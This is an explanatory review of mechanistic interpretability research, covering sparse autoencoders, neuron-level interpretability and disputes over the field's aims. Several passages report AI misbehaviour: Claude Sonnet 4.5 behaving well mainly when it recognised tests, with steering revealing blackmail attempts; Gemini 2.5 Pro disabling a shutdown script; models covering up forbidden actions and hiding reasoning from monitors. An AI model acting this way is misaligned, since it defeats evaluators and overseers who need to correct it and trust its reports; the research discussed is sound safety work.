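In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose ruled out differences in dictionary size as an explanation. They kept the model, data and dictionary size the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They then paired latents from different runs and counted the pairs that pointed in nearly the same direction. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in another run.

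Unmatched latents could still be real features. If the layer had about 440,000 real features and each run found a random 131,000 of them, two runs would share about 30%. This estimate is only an illustration, because real runs would find common features more often than rare ones. Low overlap might mean that each dictionary is an accurate but partial list, or that each run is dividing the same activations in its own way. Agreement between seeds would help to rule out the second possibility, but Paulo and Belrose didn't find it for most latents.

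Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement between seeds depended on the training recipe. Autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than ones that keep a fixed number of latents active, a newer design that usually reconstructs activations better. If the latents were the network's own units, better reconstruction should, if anything, have increased agreement. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations instead of a universal list of what the model uses.

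Another control is to train sparse autoencoders on the activations of an untrained network with random weights. These autoencoders can still score well on common summary measures of interpretability, even though the network has learned nothing. One possible reason is that text has many sparse properties and random weights largely preserve them. Some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a good average score doesn't show which ones do.

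Splitting, absorption and disagreement between seeds are mostly failures of a method. Barez and colleagues list them as failure modes of sparse autoencoders, and the absorption example supports this classification, because the network in that example has two good features and the sparsity penalty hides one of them. The results are also evidence against the assumption, common in early work on dictionary learning, that a network has one correct list of features at one correct level of detail. *Zoom In* encourages that assumption by calling features the "fundamental units" of a network. A looser definition, in which a feature is any meaningful part that affects behaviour, doesn't require it.

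### Dictionaries against simpler tools

A dictionary could still be useful even if it isn't the correct one. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the detector's training data.

A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. No single latent could fit the training examples. A classifier that combined about 20 latents fit them and worked on similar requests, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the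 reconstruction had lost information that the task needed.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Engels and Nanda, tested sparse autoencoder latents on 113 classification tasks. They made the tasks harder by using few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. These conditions might favour latents because a classifier choosing among a few meaningful quantities is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

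Latents won on some datasets, but across 113 datasets a method no better than its rivals will win some by luck, and reporting those wins can make it look useful. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding latents to a set of ordinary methods would improve results for a practitioner who uses validation data to pick the best method for each task. They found no consistent improvement. Latents had also seemed promising for spotting mislabelled data and accidental patterns in datasets, but simpler methods could do those jobs about as well.

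Both studies are evidence against sparse autoencoders as detectors of known concepts, but not against the idea that features are directions. The DeepMind result gives that idea some support, because a linear probe is a direction, and one direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary did not include that direction. Probes also have an advantage here because they are trained on labelled examples of exactly the concept being tested, and a researcher who already has such labels has little need for a method that discovers concepts.

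The same week, Anthropic published two papers that used dictionaries for discovery. Its researchers replaced parts of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders, which read the activations at one layer and predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and later ones. The replacement has 30 million latents. For a given prompt, the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, so the effect of one latent on another is its activation multiplied by a weight. If a latent for Texas has an activation of 2 and the weight to a latent for "say Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1. The researchers added up these contributions, dropped the small ones, and drew a graph of how the model got from the prompt to its answer.

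When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated latents for Texas, then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A model that connected Dallas directly to Austin would not have responded this way, so the experiment addresses an ambiguity that dictionaries at separate layers leave open.

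In the best-known example, reported in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (2025), the researchers gave Claude a line of poetry, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Latents for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the next line, although the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed these latents, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". A probe for "rabbit" might have found this too, but only if someone had already suspected that Claude plans its rhymes.

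The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers a single prompt and doesn't explain why attention went where it did. But the interventions changed the behaviour of Claude itself, not only that of the replacement model, which partly addresses the concern about studying a replacement. A latent can evidently help explain a particular case without belonging to a unique and complete list.

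In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through ordinary MLP neurons and found that these were as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On questions like the one about Dallas, small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. Using neurons required no extra training and left no reconstruction error. If this result holds generally, the success of circuit tracing is stronger evidence for looking for intermediate steps than for using any particular kind of dictionary.

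### Neurons again

Anthropic wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that it turned to dictionaries because the neuron had proved not to be "a natural unit for human understanding". Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He calls his own view a working hypothesis.

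He starts with the examples that had made his colleagues give up on neurons. He argues that the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars detects a V-shaped outline shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. Unlike the label "cats and cars", this explanation makes predictions. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables to the images that activate it, and a dobermann's face and a snail's shell to those that don't. A full account would also have to explain the neuron's response to cat legs, which Olah and colleagues reported in 2020.

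Superposition got its name from a car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this mixture. Cammarata now says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. *Toy Models of Superposition* doesn't depend on that circuit, but the circuit was the original reason to look for superposition in real networks.

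Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in the original, but he judges that 99% to 100% are in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. From the toy model, one would instead expect a network short of neurons to pack unrelated things together.

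An improved network doesn't show that the original network's neurons were clean, though. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some of the original network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and found curve detectors for angles between those covered by known neurons. A neuron can have a sensible overall theme and still combine parts that are useful to separate.

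For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B that counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because the two can mean different things. The audit estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. His 2023 project at OpenAI, by its most generous measure, had found only 1.7% of an older model's neurons interpretable.

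The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that these two figures are not directly comparable. The model, the tools and the standard of success all changed between them. In a closer comparison reported by Hindustan Times, Cammarata re-examined the older model, GPT-2 XL, and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. Much of the increase therefore doesn't come from newer models having more neurons with one main meaning. Either better tools or a looser standard could explain it.

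The standard matters because of what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. He argues that during training, a neuron starts to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. If every such chain counts as one meaning, few neurons will have more than one. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on the threshold, and cares more about why things share a neuron. Watching neurons during training can help answer that question, because recursive generalization should add each new meaning after a related one, while arbitrarily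 packed features need not appear in that order.

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), relies less on labels. In it, Tigges (who also co-wrote the paper on canonical units), Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. They describe a neuron by the computations it takes part in, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. They found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, though they concede that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

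The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks to zero on each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is a demanding test of an explanation.

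The 95% figure is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in 10 passages out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. It will flag about 59 passages, and only nine or ten of those will be correct. The 2.9% rise in loss looks larger when converted to computing power. If loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, the same assumption that made GPT-4's dictionary look poor, the rise is equivalent to losing over 40% of the computing power used in training.

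A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, tested whether the sparsity result extends to other models. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token:

| Family of models | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
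| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell, so explaining one token in a larger model requires reading more neurons. According to the reply, Goodfire left one always-active block untouched. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. These results show that a network could be too large for anyone to read even if all its neurons were readable. They don't show that the neurons are hard to describe, and inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure separately.

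The most direct challenge to the old idea of a polysemantic neuron came from Anthropic's fellows programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe that earlier work mostly asked what makes a neuron fire, and that one can also ask what it adds to the model's output. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so it can fire on unrelated inputs and do the same thing in response. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

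In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. They interpreted the outputs with a technique that translates each vector into words, which might miss a second meaning that words don't capture well. Their result also depends on changing the definition of polysemantic so that a neuron is judged by its output. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, the "John" neuron is probably still polysemantic, since a Gospel and a piece of software are distinct concepts, but its output has one meaning.

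Superposition would remain even if nearly every neuron had one meaning. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all add their outputs to a shared activation vector of only 1,600 numbers that carries information from layer to layer. If 70% of the neurons have meanings of their own, about 215,000 meanings share 1,600 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied a similar case, in which many features passed through a narrower layer. The new results count against superposition as the usual explanation for puzzling neurons, and against the argument that researchers must therefore train a dictionary before they can study a network. They do not settle how the shared vector stores so much. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already warned against treating superposition and polysemantic neurons as the same thing.

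This dispute weakens the case for sparse autoencoders more than it weakens the concept of a feature. *Zoom In* had allowed for a feature to be a single neuron, the simplest kind of direction, and Cammarata claims that features usually are single neurons. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their meanings detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Latents had also done worse than such classifiers the year before. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into models.

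Nanda's larger objection, which he made to Hindustan Times, is that even if people can make sense of some of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that they have the whole picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous testingthewaters, responds to both Goodfire publications by returning to an original purpose of the research, which was to anticipate problems that nobody had yet observed. Averages over ordinary text are weak evidence about such problems. A description that covers 99% of a neuron's strong activations may still omit the one that matters, and the weak activations that Goodfire removed could matter on a rare prompt while hardly affecting the average loss.

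## Disputes over the name and the purpose of the field

Researchers disagree about more than neurons and latents. The main texts of 2022 to 2025 also show little agreement about what mechanistic interpretability is trying to achieve, since they define it in three different ways.

In 2022, Räuker and colleagues used "mechanistic interpretability" to mean understanding a network's computations as algorithms, perhaps by translating the network into pseudocode. Bereska and Gavves kept that goal in 2024, but distinguished the field from other inner interpretability work by its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and its concern with AI safety. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues described the field as the study of the mechanisms behind generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs that were not in its training data.

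The 2022 definition describes a completed result, which very few studies have achieved. The 2025 definition describes a subject of study, so partial progress also counts. The 2024 definition includes a motive, which is awkward because two people can run the same experiment for different reasons. Someone who worked out a network's algorithm purely from an interest in mathematics would meet only half of that definition.

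### Technical and cultural meanings

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical use covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning functions that turn some of its variables into others. It excludes tests that look only at inputs and outputs, as well as methods that find only correlations, such as ordinary probes. The broad technical use covers any research that describes a model's activations or weights. The narrow cultural use covers the work of a particular community with roots in AI safety, and the broad cultural use covers all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

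Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, which requires an unbroken causal account from input to output. This would exclude the discovery of induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings. A model can use these heads to predict B after the sequence ABABA, but they are only one stage of the process. A full account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeated pattern and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

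A 2025 experiment shows how much depends on the choice of definition. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic derived a steering vector, a direction for changing a model's behaviour, from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When the team subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

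That figure is uncertain, because the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of tests and could also have had side effects. This vector led the model to attempt blackmail, but several others that completely stopped it from mentioning tests did not. Still, the experiment gave the auditors good reason to distrust the 0%.

| Definition of "mechanistic" | Does the steering experiment count? |
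|---|---|
| Understanding computations as algorithms (2022) | No. Nobody worked out how the model recognises a test |
| Complete reverse engineering, for safety (2024) | No. It has the motive but is far from complete |
| Studying the mechanisms behind generalisation (2025) | Arguably. It found a cause of good behaviour that might not carry over to real use, but not how that cause works |
| Narrow technical use | Probably. The team changed an internal representation and observed the effect |
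| Unbroken account from input to output | No |
| Broad technical use | Yes. The method works on activations |
| Both cultural uses | Yes |

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that interpretability researchers were the best people for this project "despite not being mech interp". They don't count it as mech interp because its main result was an application rather than an explanation.

### How the word spread

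According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the series of articles that began in 2020 with *Zoom In*. At the time, interpretability research in machine learning mostly meant saliency maps, a kind of input attribution for images. Olah wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from these maps, which critics increasingly distrusted.

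The distinction made sense for image models. But in 2021 researchers from the circuits project, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, which an older community had studied for years by training probes, examining neurons and intervening on networks. That community had held a workshop, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018. The newcomers differed from it more in background than in method. Many had joined the field from outside language research because they feared that AI threatened human survival, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums. Some argued against publishing it because it might help make AI more capable. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant work.

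Nanda's 2022 guide to the field shows how hard it had become to draw a technical boundary. He counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the paper on ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. Yet he placed ROME itself, which uses activation patching, outside the field. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that two other groups had applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, before the ROME paper.

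The boundary between the two communities then became less clear. Mechanistic researchers took up gradient-based attribution, which Olah had wanted to leave out, and researchers from the older community began to call their own work mechanistic, partly because the label attracted students and grants. The label is therefore weak evidence of what kind of research a paper contains.

Saphra and Wiegreffe support this history with examples and public posts, but do not count how often researchers use the word in each sense. They write from the viewpoint of the older community, though they credit the newer one with making the subject popular. Their central claim doesn't need a count, because the ROME example is enough to show that people have given different labels to work that uses the same method.

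Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, give a similar account in 2026. They write that scattered research communities converged under the term, and they include much older work in the field's history. For example, Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis in a 1991 study to follow a small network's activations as it read sentences word by word. Including such work makes the field look more continuous than it was, because most people who now use the word "mechanistic" did not start from it.

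### The case against the mechanistic programme

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for more work on interpretability and looked forward to an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also hoped interpretability would help scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences, and might one day help people judge whether an AI system is sentient. The next month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field should get less money and attention.

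Hendrycks and Hiscott's main premise is that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from weak interactions among huge numbers of parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that AI researchers should also start from high-level patterns and work down.

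They also argue that because an advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, a one-paragraph explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If the explanation left out nothing important, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. Anything it did leave out would probably be the rare cases, which matter most for safety.

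The complex-systems argument is strong against a plan to describe every neuron, but weaker against mechanistic explanation in general. Weather forecasts rely on physical laws about pressure and heat, which describe mechanisms at a coarser level than molecules. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a similar idea in interpretability called causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model can faithfully summarize a more detailed one.

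An investigator may need to explain only one behaviour, but the compression argument also assumes that an explanation has to cover the whole model. A short explanation can reveal a rare case. For example, the explanation of the network that adds five-digit numbers predicted its failures on long chains of carries. But that network was tiny, and nobody has a comparably good explanation of a large language model.

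Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, describing five disappointments: images optimised to activate neurons, saliency maps, the "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a circuit study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and sparse autoencoders. The Chinchilla study took months and found a group of components that seemed to perform a task, but they did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent".

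This judgment depends on what counts as mechanistic. The list of failures includes saliency maps, although Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude them. If "mechanistic" covers every method for looking inside a model, it also covers representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks helped to develop and he and Hiscott recommend. Representation engineers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, for instance to make a model more honest. Lindsey's steering vector is a similar tool, so sceptics and supporters could both claim its success as support for their position.

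The term covers other successes when it is used broadly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, lists several cases in which interpretability led to better models. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. These cases refute the claim that returns were close to zero. They are weaker evidence that interpretability helps with safety, because they mainly improved models' performance.

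### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Some of the field's leaders came to share part of this pessimism. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer networks. Three of the eight (Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai) had co-written the 2025 open-problems paper, which presented reverse engineering as necessary.

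Their programme aims to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, turn out well. They want research to produce useful results within about ten years, and particularly value work that does so within two to five, in case AGI comes soon. They also believe that researchers easily fool themselves without an outside test of progress.

A project in this programme has a long-term goal, called a North Star, and a proxy task that researchers can attempt now. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, for example, the proxy task might be to train a model to have a hidden aim and ask other researchers to discover it. Researchers are meant to try the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals, and invent new methods only when those fail.

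The team's main evidence comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers improved the reconstruction of activations at a given level of sparsity, but they could not say what the smaller error made possible. They learned more from trying to use the autoencoders, as when they tried and failed to build a more reliable detector of harmful requests. They concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unexpected things, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for does better with a dataset made for the purpose.

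Nanda and colleagues also describe a case in which they needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a simulated computer, and it had been told that a shutdown would come before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the computer's shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied. Reading a model's reasoning and editing its prompt are not mechanistic by either technical definition, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

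One objection to the programme is that important discoveries rarely come from planning backwards from a goal. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. The comparison is less persuasive because it leaves out the many curious researchers who found nothing. Nanda and colleagues leave room for curiosity, but they recommend exploring for a fixed period (they aim for two weeks) and then looking for a task that can confirm the findings. Lindsey's team works with fewer limits. He considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. His team's work on evaluation awareness began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use.

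Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that recognises only explicit plans to lie could score perfectly on a test set in which the model always writes down such plans, but miss a model that deceives people without writing down a plan.

### Leo Gao's defence of full understanding

Within a week, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao had led OpenAI's study of sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, but stressed that he was giving his own opinion, not his team's.

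He gives two reasons for wanting full understanding. First, a model's behaviour may be consistent with several explanations, especially if the model is scheming. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Second, future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working.

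Gao also rejects the suggestion that ambitious research has no outside test of progress. Researchers can, for instance, write explanations of when features activate, use them to simulate the activations, and measure how much worse the model performs with the simulated values. He reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty left to measure, though a sceptic could conclude that the goal is too far away.

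Gao's best evidence is his team's work on circuit sparsity, which trains models to have simpler circuits. The 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 Small has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

The new circuits also pass a slightly harder test. To check a circuit, researchers replace all activity outside it with an average. The earlier study averaged over prompts for the same task. Each of those prompts should be completed with a name, so the average could still indicate that a name should come next, and the circuit would not have to supply that information. Gao's team averages over all of the training text, which removes most of that help.

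An important weakness of the comparison is that GPT-2 Small was an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones from scratch to be interpretable. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models. He also admits that neurons picked at random from the new models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He suggests a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, as the next target.

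In reply, one commenter asked what full understanding would mean, since no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind. A person might instead look up the relevant details for each question, but to be certain of the answer they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that made it wrong. The commenter saw no reason to call the goal ambitious instead of pragmatic if it is only to give better-supported answers than simpler methods do, but liked most of the ambitious research and wanted it to continue.

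Another commenter argued for keeping the two separate because a model trained to remove a warning signal may learn to hide the signal and keep the bad behaviour. A deeper understanding might show developers the cause of the problem, which they could then correct without training against the signal.

The clearest disagreement between the two programmes is about evidence. Nanda and colleagues would judge ambitious research by its results on useful tasks, and Gao by how completely and faithfully it explains a model. They would therefore value an interpretable GPT-1 differently. Gao expects it to teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Nanda and colleagues demand a stronger justification for projects on very small language models, whose quirks may not carry over to advanced ones.

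Cammarata's October 2026 essay on readable neurons revived hopes for the ambitious programme. Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions, some of which described mechanistic interpretability as "all but solved", while Gao and other specialists were much calmer. Goodfire's neuron descriptions had done fairly well on an easier version of Gao's test that replaced only the strong activations of single neurons, not a whole model's activations at once.

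### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's reports on language models did much to make the term mainstream, and its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that this had changed over the past year. The team now focuses on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science, including work that describes what a model is doing at several levels of abstraction.

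Nanda and colleagues had given slow progress as one reason for changing course. Lindsey begins with the need for interpretability, noting that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Developers also need to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, which is close to the subject of the 2025 definition.

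Another reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the simplest method in the pragmatic programme, which is to read the model's reasoning. The team at Google DeepMind could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown this way, but the method works only if the written reasoning contains the explanation. The trend also supports Gao's warning that methods nobody fully understands may stop working as models change. Lindsey's response, however, is to improve tools that monitor activations, which may not require understanding the whole model.

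### Six orientations

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues treats the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations:

| Orientation | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Reduce safety problems, using proxy tasks to measure progress | Suppressing a model's awareness of tests |
| Ambitious | Understand a model's mechanisms completely | Working towards an interpretable GPT-1 |
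| Developmental | Describe how models learn | Explaining why an addition network learns each digit at a separate time |
| Across time | Find the causes of a model's behaviour | Tracing an answer back to the training texts that influenced it |
| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves | Asking a model whether someone has added a concept to its activations |
| Automated | Make discoveries on a larger scale with software | AI agents that experiment on neurons and describe them |

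Barez and colleagues compare the six orientations and offer advice on choosing among them, but the orientations are defined by different criteria. "Pragmatic" and "ambitious" describe what counts as success, "developmental" describes what to study, and "automated" describes who or what does the work. One project can therefore belong to several. Goodfire's agents, for example, do automated research that also serves the ambitious goal. This is a good reason not to regard the orientations as six separate fields.

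Some of the work is still hard to fit under any technical definition of mechanistic interpretability. The survey includes the pragmatic orientation even though Nanda and colleagues say their programme is broader than the field. Work on models' self-reports is also hard to fit, because a self-report is just more output unless researchers compare it with the model's activations or test it in some other way. This work is connected to the rest mostly by shared people, tools and worries about AI, as Saphra and Wiegreffe's cultural definitions would suggest.

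Saphra and Wiegreffe predicted in 2024 that people concerned with AI safety might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, taking some of its funding with them, while others carried on out of scientific curiosity. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic dropped complete reverse engineering as their main goal but kept studying the insides of models. Their members still exchange ideas with researchers who have other aims, and both Nanda and Lindsey commented on drafts of Gao's defence. Mechanistic interpretability is therefore better described, for now, as one field with several aims, provided that "field" means a community of researchers and not a single method or standard of success.
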